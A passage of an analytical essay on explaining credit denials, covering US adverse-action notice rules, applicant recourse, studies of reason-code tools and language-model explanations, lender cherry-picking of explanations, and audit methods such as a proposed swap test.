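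Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest repeating the analysis and keeping only the connections that appear in most runs. Their results fit with Mahale's if repeated runs of one method share a core set of connections while different methods give different results. In that case, prescribing one method and running it repeatedly would produce fairly consistent evidence.

Agreement reached in this way would not show that the explanation is right. If every lender had to use settings that favour late layers, every filing would mention late layers, even for models with an equally good circuit elsewhere. Mahale's results also suggest that prescribing one or two settings would achieve little. A full list could go out of date quickly, given that one of the seven published scoring rules did not run.

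Interpretability researchers have not agreed on standards that a regulator could adopt. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third paper found that both were partly correct but could not be compared because their methods differed. Lan and colleagues want researchers to develop shared guidelines through continuous public review, and warn against treating the result as a definitive checklist.

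US bank supervisors have moved away from detailed requirements. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) states that it sets no enforceable standards and that supervisors will not criticise a bank for departing from it. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports that the overhaul also rescinded the OCC's 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models. The new guidance describes "effective challenge", in which independent experts critically examine a model and have enough standing to force changes. The guidance doesn't cover generative AI, but a bank could apply effective challenge to any explanation it relies on.

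In practice, this would mean giving the model and the rejected application to a second team without telling it what the first team found. If both teams trace the denial to late payments, differences between their circuits matter little. If one team finds late payments and the other finds a gap in employment, the lender has no sound basis for giving either as the reason from the circuits alone. It would do better to change those entries in the application and see which one alters the decision.

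## Whether the applicant can act on a stated reason

A lender can change one entry in an application and rerun the model in seconds, but the applicant has to change the fact behind the entry, which may take years or be impossible. The usefulness of a stated reason also depends on whether the applicant wants to correct an error, improve the next application or contest the decision.

### What a US notice has to make possible

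Applicants get the most legal help with correcting errors. Under a Federal Reserve rule published by the law firm Severson & Werson (2011), a lender that relied on a credit report must tell the applicant about the right to a free copy and the right to dispute inaccurate or incomplete information with the agency that compiled it. That agency cannot explain why the lender refused, according to sample forms reprinted by CustomsMobile, so applicants need the lender's reasons to know which entries to check. These rights concern only the report, so they would not help someone whose rent receipts the lender had misread.

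An applicant who wants to contest the decision learns from the notice where to complain. Consumer Finance Monitor's *ECOA and FCRA Adverse Action Notice Overview* (2025) lists among the required contents a statement about the ban on discrimination and the name and address of the lender's main regulator. The applicant can also sue. But the notice rules do not require the lender to reconsider the application, whereas the EU's Consumer Credit Directive lets consumers request a review.

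Congress hoped, but did not require, that notices would help people improve their next application. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) quotes a prediction in the Act's legislative history of "a pervasive and valuable educational benefit" from telling people where their credit standing was deficient. Yet a lender need not say how much a factor would have to change, or even in which direction. Some valid reasons, such as the CFPB's example that the applicant is a minor, leave the applicant nothing to do but wait. No rule requires a lender to check that people who address the stated reasons would then be approved.

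### How a true reason can fail the applicant

A true reason gives the applicant no recourse if they cannot change the factor it cites, or if changing it would not be enough. The scorecard applicant with 90 points could not have reached the cutoff of 145 by earning the maximum on any single factor. In more complex models, interactions between factors can cause the same problem.

Changing one factor can also make another worse. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a lender that considers income and length of employment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the lender adds annual income in thousands of dollars to twice the number of years in the current job and approves anyone who reaches 60. An applicant who earns $45,000 and has held the same job for five years scores 55. The lender truthfully says that another $5,000 of income would have been enough. The applicant moves to a job that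 pays $52,000, which resets the years to zero, and now scores 52. Staying another year and getting a $3,000 raise would have brought the score to 60.

Barocas and colleagues criticize both principal reasons and counterfactual explanations because both include only a few factors. To decide which factors to include, a lender has to put dollars and years on a common scale, which it usually derives from the spread of values in its data. One lender might treat a year in a job as equivalent to $5,000 of income, and another as equivalent to $10,000. They could give the same person different advice, and neither figure reflects how hard the change would be for that person.

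The lender also knows little about the rest of the applicant's life. Someone offered a job with better health insurance would be unwise to turn it down just to lengthen their employment record. By the time the applicant has made a change, the lender may have retrained its model. Barocas and colleagues mention a proposal that lenders should treat a counterfactual as a promise and approve anyone who makes the specified change. Even then, the loan might carry an interest rate the applicant would never accept, because the explanation only covered approval.

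Counterfactuals can also make a decision harder to contest. A search for the easiest change may skip a characteristic that the applicant cannot alter, even if the decision largely depended on it. The applicant would then get practical advice but no hint of discrimination. Principal reasons are better suited to revealing such grounds, which is a good argument for keeping them even when the applicant cannot act on them.

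Barocas and colleagues do not think lenders can easily avoid these problems. A lender could tailor its advice by collecting more information about people's health, families and plans, but that would invade their privacy. It could offer many alternative changes, but might then reveal its model. And if it chooses which change to recommend, it can choose the one that earns it the most interest.

In *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos tested the point about unknown circumstances with 100 participants. The participants acted as career counsellors for students whose internship applications had been rejected, and chose courses for each student to take before reapplying. The rejection letter gave either one example profile that would have succeeded or a ranked list of the three most important skills, much like reason codes.

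Participants succeeded about equally often with both kinds of letter, 78.5 percent of the time with the counterfactual and 77.2 percent with the reason codes. When the course timetable made the counterfactual's recommendations slow to complete, participants who followed them needed an average of 2.90 semesters, compared with 2.47 for those with reason codes. Still, 74 percent of participants preferred the counterfactuals. The task favored reason codes, though, because a course could improve every skill on the list, whereas a rejected borrower may receive four reasons that effort cannot change.

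### How often changing one factor would work

Cheon, Wernerfelt and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, measured how often that happens on lending data. For each factor, they consider every value that the applicant could move it to, leaving the other factors alone except where they must change too. They then run the model on the resulting applications:

Responsiveness of a factor = reachable applications the model approves / all reachable applications

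In their small example, a model rejects a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor. It would approve this applicant with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans has a responsiveness of 2/3. Adding a guarantor always leads to approval, so it has a responsiveness of 1. Age has a responsiveness of 0 because the applicant cannot choose it. The 2/3 gives equal weight to paying off one loan and paying off all three, so it is not a realistic probability of success.

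Cheon and colleagues trained models on three public datasets. For each rejected applicant, they wrote a notice naming the four factors with the largest Shapley values. All figures in the table are percentages of rejected applicants.

| Data and model | No possible change works | One factor is enough | Two or more must change | Notice names no factor that works alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity, logistic regression | 22.2 | 41.0 | 36.8 | 77.3 |
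| Home equity, boosted trees | 53.1 | 25.3 | 21.6 | 82.3 |
| German credit, logistic regression | 7.4 | 74.2 | 18.3 | 100.0 |
| German credit, boosted trees | 11.8 | 68.2 | 20.0 | 99.1 |
| Kaggle credit data, logistic regression | 15.6 | 72.4 | 12.0 | 46.8 |
| Kaggle credit data, boosted trees | 11.5 | 76.0 | 12.5 | 43.3 |

The last column somewhat understates how well Shapley values perform, because some applicants have no sufficient factor for any method to name. With logistic regression on the home-equity data, at most 41.0 percent of notices could have named one, and 22.7 percent did. Shapley values clearly failed on the German data, where about 70 percent of notices could have named a sufficient factor but almost none did. Applicants can change only 9 of the 36 inputs in that dataset, so a method that ignores this will mostly name factors they cannot change.

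On the home-equity data, leaving out the unchangeable inputs raised the share of logistic regression notices with at least one useful factor only from 22.7 to 29.7 percent. These figures are optimistic because Cheon and colleagues ruled out only changes that are impossible for everyone. They counted a higher income as reachable even for applicants who could not earn it.

An applicant may also need to know how far to change a factor, and in which direction. In a version of the Kaggle data with exact amounts, a boosted-tree model rejected someone using 99 percent of their credit. It would have approved them at 66 percent, rejected them at 55 percent, and approved them again below about 50 percent. Another applicant, who earned $4,100 a month, could have got the loan by earning at least $581 less.

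Barocas and colleagues had thought it unrealistic that a credit model would learn, or be allowed to learn, to reward a lower income. Lenders can prevent such reversals with constraints like those Nair and colleagues put on their network. But logistic regression never reverses direction in this way, and its notices still mostly named factors that would not have changed the decision on their own.

Cheon and colleagues suggest replacing Shapley values with their scores, and withholding explanations from people whom no change could help. That would be hard to reconcile with US law, which entitles every rejected applicant to reasons and does not let the lender omit a principal reason because it is unresponsive. A lender could instead state the principal reasons and add a separate line saying which single changes, if any, would have led to approval. Learning that no single change would have worked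 could discourage an applicant, but it could also spare them a year of pointless effort.

### A family that fixes the stated problem

Some decisions depend on several rules, any one of which is enough for a denial. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, a study by Arunkumar V, examines how language models explain such decisions. In its main example, a family applying for public housing has net assets above the $100,000 limit and owns a home suitable to live in. Under the federal rules, either fact bars admission.

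Gemma-4-12B, given the rules and the application, explained that the family's assets were over the limit and cited the correct regulation. If the family brought its assets under $100,000 and reapplied, the housing authority would deny the application again because the family owns a home. The explanation was true, but acting on it alone could not have made the family eligible. The study treats assets and home ownership as independent, though the proceeds from selling a home might put a real family back over the asset limit.

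The study tests whether changing the facts an explanation cites could reverse the decision. This is possible only if the explanation cites at least one changeable fact from every set of facts that is enough for a denial. Here, the applicant's assets are enough on their own, and so is the applicant's home. An explanation that cites both facts covers both sets, but one that cites only assets leaves out the home, which would still lead to a denial if the assets changed.

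Arunkumar applied this test to 141,750 explanations by 20 language models. The explanations covered seven rule systems, three for US benefits (food assistance, public housing and student aid) and four for access to computer systems. In six of the seven, when a denial had several independent reasons, naming only one correct reason almost never gave the person a way to reverse the denial. In the seventh, the reasons depended on the same fact about the person's role, so changing that fact was enough to reverse it.

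For denials with several reasons, checks of correctness did not detect whether an explanation offered recourse. One check tested whether the explanation named a rule that had really applied. Given one explanation that offered recourse and one that did not, it scored the first higher 49 percent of the time, about as often as guessing would. The letter about assets passes this check, and so does a letter that mentions both assets and the home. For denials with only one reason, the applicant only needs to know the right rule, and the same check succeeded 93 percent of the time on the smaller open models' explanations.

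Language models used as judges had the same weakness. Three of them rated 84 to 89 percent of the explanations 4 or 5 out of 5 for correctness. When the judges were asked instead whether changing exactly the named facts would get the request approved, GPT-6 Luna scored the better explanation higher 97 percent of the time, but the weakest judge did so only 67 percent of the time.

Explanations from the stronger models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, offered recourse in 99 percent of the multiple-reason cases where recourse was possible. For the smaller open models, the rate ranged from 23 to 70 percent. The table shows how often each group's explanations offered recourse, by number of independent reasons.

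| Independent reasons | Small open models | Small open models asked for every rule | Open models with reasoning on | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 59% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| Three | 33% | 71% | 92% | 98% |
| Four or more | 12% | 43% | 76% | 84% |

Asking the models for every rule helped far more than asking what the applicant should change. The second request made almost no difference in the three models Arunkumar tried it on. The table's measure of success is also lenient, because it counts an explanation as a success if any change to the cited facts would lead to approval, even one the explanation never suggests. When Arunkumar applied the exact changes those three models recommended, only 17 to 21 percent of the explanations led to approval.

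### Where lenders have similar rules

The percentages apply to eligibility rules and do not carry over to the credit scores used in lending. An applicant who improves one factor in a credit score usually gets closer to the cutoff, whereas the housing family gained nothing by fixing one of its two problems. The models were also explaining decisions made by a separate set of exact rules rather than their own.

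But some lenders do use rules of this kind, such as rejecting everyone with a bankruptcy in the past two years. The CFPB's comments also mention automatic denials for a bad credit history with the same lender, and require the lender to disclose the specific factor responsible. Suppose an applicant has both problems, and the lender's software checks for bankruptcy first and stops at the first rule that applies. The notice names only the bankruptcy, which is arguably correct because the lender never considered the applicant's credit history with it. Two years later the applicant tries again, and the lender rejects them because of that history.

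If the applicant failed only the bankruptcy rule, the score could be the next obstacle. When a rule has already decided the case, the stated reasons must come from that stage, so the notice omits that the score would also have been too low. The lender could easily fix much of this by checking every rule and naming all that apply. It could also calculate the score anyway and mention separately that it was below the cutoff.

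Lenders could repeat the housing mistake by letting language models write their notices. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* describes proposals to give a language model the results of an input attribution and have it write the explanation, often from only a few top-ranked factors. If the model receives four factors, its explanation cannot include a fifth obstacle. In the eligibility study, Gemma-4-31B offered recourse in 97 percent of the multiple-reason cases when it was given the rules and in 58 percent when it was not.

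### From a circuit to a different application

The fourth premise of the argument for mechanistic explanations is that the facts they reveal can be stated as short, specific reasons that serve the applicant. Those facts are the wrong kind for recourse, because analysts test a mechanistic explanation by altering the model's internal features, while an applicant can change only the facts in the application.

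In the earlier invented trace of a denial, the model would have approved the application if the activation for financial distress had been 2 instead of 4. But 3 of the 4 units came from late payments, which the applicant cannot undo, and only 1 came from heavy credit use. Each unit added 0.5 to the margin in favour of "deny". Paying off the cards would therefore lower that margin from 0.8 to 0.3 at best, and the model would still deny the application.

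The trace is useful because it suggests that the obvious advice would fail. But it describes only what the model did with the original application. If the applicant paid off the cards with a personal loan, the new application would include that loan, and the model's output might depend on internal features that were inactive the first time. The lender could find out by running the new application, without using the trace. A complete account of the model might predict its response to any application, but it would not show which changes this applicant can make.

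Finding recourse therefore takes a search over possible applications. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) pointed out that one can state a counterfactual without knowing the causal relationship behind it. *Agentic Search for Counterfactual Recourse under Fixed LLM Budgets* (Tabei, 2026) describes one such search. A language model suggests edits to a rejected application, such as a higher income and a smaller loan. The software discards any that break set limits, for example by changing something the applicant can't change, then runs the rest through the decision model and builds on the most promising versions. The search never examines the decision model's internal workings.

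On four datasets, this search found more distinct changes that worked than three existing methods did, although one of those methods was faster and changed fewer factors. The methods had different computing limits, so the comparison is not entirely even. Having several options matters because the applicant, unlike the lender, knows which of them are feasible.

If the decision model is a language model, its own advice about what an applicant should change can be unreliable. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found that such models tend to suggest changes that work but are much larger than necessary, and that smaller suggested changes are less likely to work. An applicant might be told that doubling their income would secure the loan when another $2,000 would be enough, or that another $500 would be enough when it would not.

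A search can also find changes that work for bad reasons. Suppose replacing "overdue" with "late" in an applicant's letter turns a denial into an approval. The lender would not want to give that as advice, because the applicant's finances are the same. Tests on the model's internal features might show that a detector for the word "overdue" caused the denial. In that case, the lender should correct the model and reconsider the application.

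## When stated reasons become boilerplate

A notice can name a factor that the model really used and still give the applicant almost no information about their own case. A stated reason is boilerplate when its wording stays the same even though the grounds for the decisions differ. Standard wording alone is harmless. If a lender rejects 500 people for a recent bankruptcy and prints "recent bankruptcy" in all 500 letters, the letters match because the grounds match. But if it prints "credit history" for bankruptcies, late payments and short credit records alike, the phrase is accurate in every letter, but applicants can't learn from it which of these led to their rejection.

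Letters can use the same phrases for decisions reached through different internal steps, since US law requires them to state only the factors behind each decision. Finding boilerplate requires comparing many letters with those factors.

### What lenders have done

In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, a study with FinRegLab, Blattner and Spiess (2023) explain why lenders like broad phrases. Using the reasons on the regulation's sample form, or similar ones, reduces legal uncertainty and reveals little to competitors. Applicants may also find the phrases easier to understand than the names of a model's inputs. Some phrases on the form, such as "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested", are fairly informative, but others, such as "Length of employment", are not. Blattner and Spiess ask how much information is lost when a lender compresses 100, 1,000 or 10,000 inputs into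 four reason codes, though they do not count how many lenders rely on the form.

The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (January 2025) describes problems with notices from auto lenders, some of whose models used more than a thousand inputs. The lenders had not validated that their processes for selecting reasons produced accurate results, and examiners told them to do so. The CFPB does not report how many notices, if any, gave a wrong reason. It also does not name the lenders, and it uses the plural even where a finding may concern only one.

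The same publication discusses card lenders' models, but those findings are about race. Examiners found worse outcomes for Black and Hispanic applicants and used open-source software to search for alternative models. For most of the models they reviewed, they found an alternative that appeared able to reduce the disparities meaningfully with comparable accuracy. The CFPB has since removed the effects test from Regulation B, which weakens the legal basis for such a search. Still, the examinations show that a regulator can work directly with a lender's model.

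The Massachusetts case against Earnest Operations, a student loan company, shows in more detail how wrong reasons might get into letters. DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025) reports that the state's attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement on 10 July 2025. The Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance* alleges that employees who rejected applications by hand had to choose one to three reasons from a fixed drop-down menu. At various times, the menu allegedly lacked some of the educational factors in Earnest's models, which included the average loan default rate at the applicant's school. If the real reason was missing, employees picked another. Earnest also used a model to generate reasons automatically. When that model gave no specific reason, the application allegedly went to an employee who had no insight into why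 the credit model had declined it.

Earnest denies all of this and settled without admitting any of it, so no court has decided whether the notices were inaccurate. The payment also settled claims about discrimination and the discretion given to loan staff, so it does not show what inaccurate notices alone would cost a lender.

If the allegations are true, an opaque model was only part of the problem. Earnest's model for refinancing student loans began as a scorecard with factors and weights chosen by people. Anyone with access to it could have seen that it used the school's default rate, but employees could not give that as a reason if it was not on the menu. The attorney general also alleged that this factor penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White applicants. A rejected applicant whose letter cited something else would not have known to complain about the default rate.

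### How well the tools identify reasons

Blattner and Spiess tested software that lenders can use to find the factors behind a denial. They sampled real credit bureau records of 3,000 people whose predicted risk of default was above 10 percent, which they treated as the cutoff for rejection. Nine tools, five from technology companies and four open-source, each named four factors for each person, though some companies did not cover every model.

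One test looked for another applicant with nearly the same values on the four named factors. If the model would approve that applicant, something other than those factors must have contributed to the denial. Another test improved the rejected applicant's four factors, within the range found in the data, and checked whether the model would then approve them. The table gives averages for complex models with hundreds of inputs. LIME fits a simple linear model to the complex model's behaviour around one applicant.

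| How the tool chose four factors | Similar applicants approved (low is good) | Denials reversed by improving the factors (high is good) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest harmful Shapley values | 4% | 13% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% |
| At random | 33% | 2% |

On complex models, LIME did little better than chance. Two other tools also did worse than those in the first row. They ranked Shapley values by size alone, so they could select a factor that had helped the applicant. Even with the best tools, changing the selected factors would seldom have reversed the denial, partly because many of these applicants were far from the cutoff and partly because each factor in such a model has a small effect. These tests compare tools with one another and with chance, and cannot establish that a tool found the most important factors.

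The tools also produced different sets of reasons for the same denial. The next table shows how many of the four reasons two tools shared on average, first by exact factor and then by the broader categories Blattner and Spiess used to group the factors.

| Tools compared | Exact factors | 14 categories, such as loan balance | 4 types of loan product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest harmful Shapley values | 1.79 | 2.25 | 3.10 |
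| LIME | 0.31 | 1.51 | 2.41 |

Blattner and Spiess find the increase encouraging because it suggests that good tools often pick different measures of the same thing, such as the change in all of an applicant's balances and the change in their store card balances. But the LIME tools also agreed much more often, even though they had hardly ever named the same factor and had done poorly on the other tests. With only four labels, tools will almost inevitably agree sometimes, so two tools that produce the same phrase may both be wrong about the factor.

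The credit bureau had required the researchers to mask the descriptions of some inputs, so the study stopped before the last step, which is to turn factors into printed reason codes.

### From an internal feature to a printed phrase

A lender that took its reasons from a model's internal features would need more steps to reach the same kind of phrase. Its analysts would measure how active a feature was and how much it contributed to the denial, then look up the label another language model had written for it. Software would assign the label to a reason category, and each category would have a printed phrase. Suppose a lender's language model reads bank statements and payslips and rejects three people who applied for the same loan.

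| Applicant | What activated the feature | Machine-written label | Category | Printed phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse worker earning $1,900 a month | Repayments that would take half of the income | Low income for this loan | Income | Income insufficient for amount of credit requested |
| Freelance designer averaging $5,200 | Long gaps between payments | Irregular income | Income | Income insufficient for amount of credit requested |
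| Nurse earning $5,400 | The name of a staffing agency on the payslips | Low-paid work | Income | Income insufficient for amount of credit requested |

The phrase is accurate for the warehouse worker, who could apply for a smaller loan. It is wrong for the designer, who earns enough but needs to show that the income is steady. The designer's label was right, but the category was too broad. The nurse's label was itself wrong because the feature detects an agency's name, and labels often miss this kind of difference. The nurse has grounds to contest the decision but would learn from the letter only that earning more might help.

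The model might reject another warehouse worker with the same pay because a different feature detected the low income on a tax return. The phrase used for the first worker would also be correct for the second, since the factor would be the same even though the mechanism was different.

The lender could correct the designer's letter by adding a reason code for irregular income, but it would be harder to add codes for everything the model can detect. With 2,000 internal features relevant to credit and 40 reason codes, each code would cover 50 features on average. Broad categories would also tend to rank first because they combine the effects of several features. If three income features each added 0.3 to the margin for denial and one feature for late payments added 0.7, income would rank first with 0.9. With narrower categories, late payments would rank first because that feature had the largest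 single effect.

### Choosing the convenient explanation

The lender controls all these steps and may care which reason they produce. Bordt and colleagues, who worry about explanations given by a party whose interests oppose the recipient's, argue that a complex model can be explained in many defensible ways and that nothing in the model makes one of them uniquely correct. The lender can therefore choose the explanation that suits it without making what an expert could call a mistake.

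The bank can vary the explanation method and its settings. In a public German credit dataset, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. The bank can also vary the model. On a medical dataset, two models agreed on 94 percent of their predictions, but their Shapley values could differ even for a patient on whom they agreed. A bank could choose between two equally accurate credit models partly by the reasons they would produce. It can also vary the reference group. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, doing so often changed the leading reason.

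Some of the reasons a lender could choose would not be defensible, since Blattner and Spiess's tests separated better tools from worse ones. But even the better tools shared fewer than half of their exact factors on complex models, so a lender that ran several of them could still choose which factors to state.

The conflict of interest is also only partial. A lender that rejects someone because of a mistake in a credit report loses a good customer, so it has some reason to help applicants find errors, but much less reason to volunteer a ground that looks like discrimination.

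Later researchers have asked whether anyone could catch a lender doing this. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, call an explanation cherry-picked if another one ranks higher by the provider's own criterion. In their example, a bank claims to prefer explanations that change the fewest factors. It tells a woman that she would have got the loan with €10,000 more income and two more years of work, and does not mention that she would also have got it if she had been a man.

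They then used census data to simulate a provider that secretly avoided any explanation involving sex, relationship or marital status. An auditor had the model, the code and the stated criterion for choosing explanations. When that criterion was the fewest changes, the auditor could detect nothing in the first 10 cases, because the chosen explanations tied with the best ones. Among the first 100 cases, 8 explanations were worse than an available alternative. When the criterion was the smallest overall change, which produces fewer ties, the auditor could detect the provider's avoidance from the first 10 cases.

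A provider could still generate all the explanations, pick the one it liked and then state a criterion that favoured it. Hinns and colleagues therefore trust standard, reproducible procedures more than detecting such selection afterwards. For a lender, this means fixing the method, the categories and the reference group in advance.

Applicants have even less chance of catching a lender on their own. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) considered people who pool their decisions and explanations but cannot see the model. An explanation of one denial often implies a claim about similar applicants, for example that the model rejects nearly everyone in the same position. To test that claim, the group needs several people in that position. If only one applicant in 100,000 is, a random sample of 100,000 will contain only about one. Explanations of models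 with many inputs often cover a far smaller share of applicants, which makes checking them practically impossible. Their proof covers LIME and some other methods but not Shapley values, so it does not apply directly to many lenders' reason codes.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that checking explanations requires an outside auditor with more access to the model. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a related proof that a provider can make an unfair model look fair, even when its predictions are public, if the auditor relies on explanations instead of inspecting the model.

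### Testing notices against the model

An examiner can have that access. But Bordt and colleagues argue that anyone who can run the model should ignore the explanations and test the model itself, for instance by comparing approval rates between groups. This is good advice for finding discrimination, and the CFPB's examiners did much the same with the card lenders. It is less suitable for notices, because the law requires the stated reasons to be accurate, and an examiner can't check that without reading them.

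To check the reasons in an old letter, an examiner needs the application, the model that scored it and the stated reasons. The Earnest settlement provides for most of this. Earnest must keep the inputs and prediction for each application, list each model's parameters and dates of use, and document its automated decisions for four years. It must also be able to validate each reason on every notice. The Massachusetts Attorney General can request the raw data on the state's consumers. These terms bind only Earnest, but they show that a regulator can ask for reasons that someone can check one by one.

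Comparing the named factors with random ones, as Blattner and Spiess did, would not expose boilerplate, because a tool that gave everyone the same four influential factors would easily beat chance. An examiner could use a harder comparison, a swap test against another rejected applicant's notice. The version here is an illustration with invented figures, not an established audit method.

The examiner takes a rejected applicant, sets the factors in that person's notice to the reference applicant's values, and measures how much of the score gap between the two closes. Then the examiner starts again from the original application, but corrects the factors named in a stranger's notice of the same length. Averaged over many applicants,

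Individual content = share of gap closed by own notice − share closed by stranger's notice

If applicants' own notices close 60 percent of the gap and other applicants' notices close 55 percent, the individual content accounts for only 5 percentage points. Most applicants would be hardly worse informed if the lender sent them someone else's notice.

A low figure does not prove that the notices are boilerplate, because the applicants may have had the same problems. The examiner can check this by finding the four factors that would most reduce each applicant's gap.

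| Lender | Own notice | Stranger's notice | Best four factors | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 55% | 85% | Boilerplate: the notices miss important individual grounds |
| B | 60% | 55% | 62% | Standard wording: the applicants had similar problems |
| C | 60% | 20% | 65% | The notices are specific to each person |

The test also exposes vague phrases if the examiner corrects every input that a phrase covers. "Credit history" might cover 200 inputs, and correcting all of them would close much of the gap for almost any applicant. Using a stranger's notice would then close nearly as much of the gap as using the applicant's own. The results depend on the reference applicant, so the examiner should use the one the lender recorded in advance and try at least one other.

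A poor result would not show which phrase covered different grounds, but mechanistic evidence could help identify it. An examiner could collect all the denials that cited insufficient income and sort them by the internal features that contributed most. The warehouse worker, the designer and the nurse would fall into three groups. The examiner could then replace the staffing agency's name on the nurse's payslips with a hospital's and rerun the application. If the model now approved it, the notice had given the wrong reason.

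In this procedure, the examiner uses the internal features to choose what to test and gets the evidence from the edited application. A wrong label would waste some of the examiner's time but would not mislead an applicant. Disagreement between analysts, which Mahale measured with the flip rate, would also matter less, because both could test their suggestions on the same application. The examiner would have to run or prescribe the analysis, since a lender that supplied its own could again choose a convenient one. The undetected signal about race in Tripathy and Buckmann's mortgage model shows that finding no suspicious feature would not clear the lender.

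An examiner would not need such suggestions for a model with 20 ordinary factors, because changing each factor in turn is quick. Suggestions from inside the model would be most useful for a file with 600 bank transactions and a personal letter, where there are too many possible edits to try them all.
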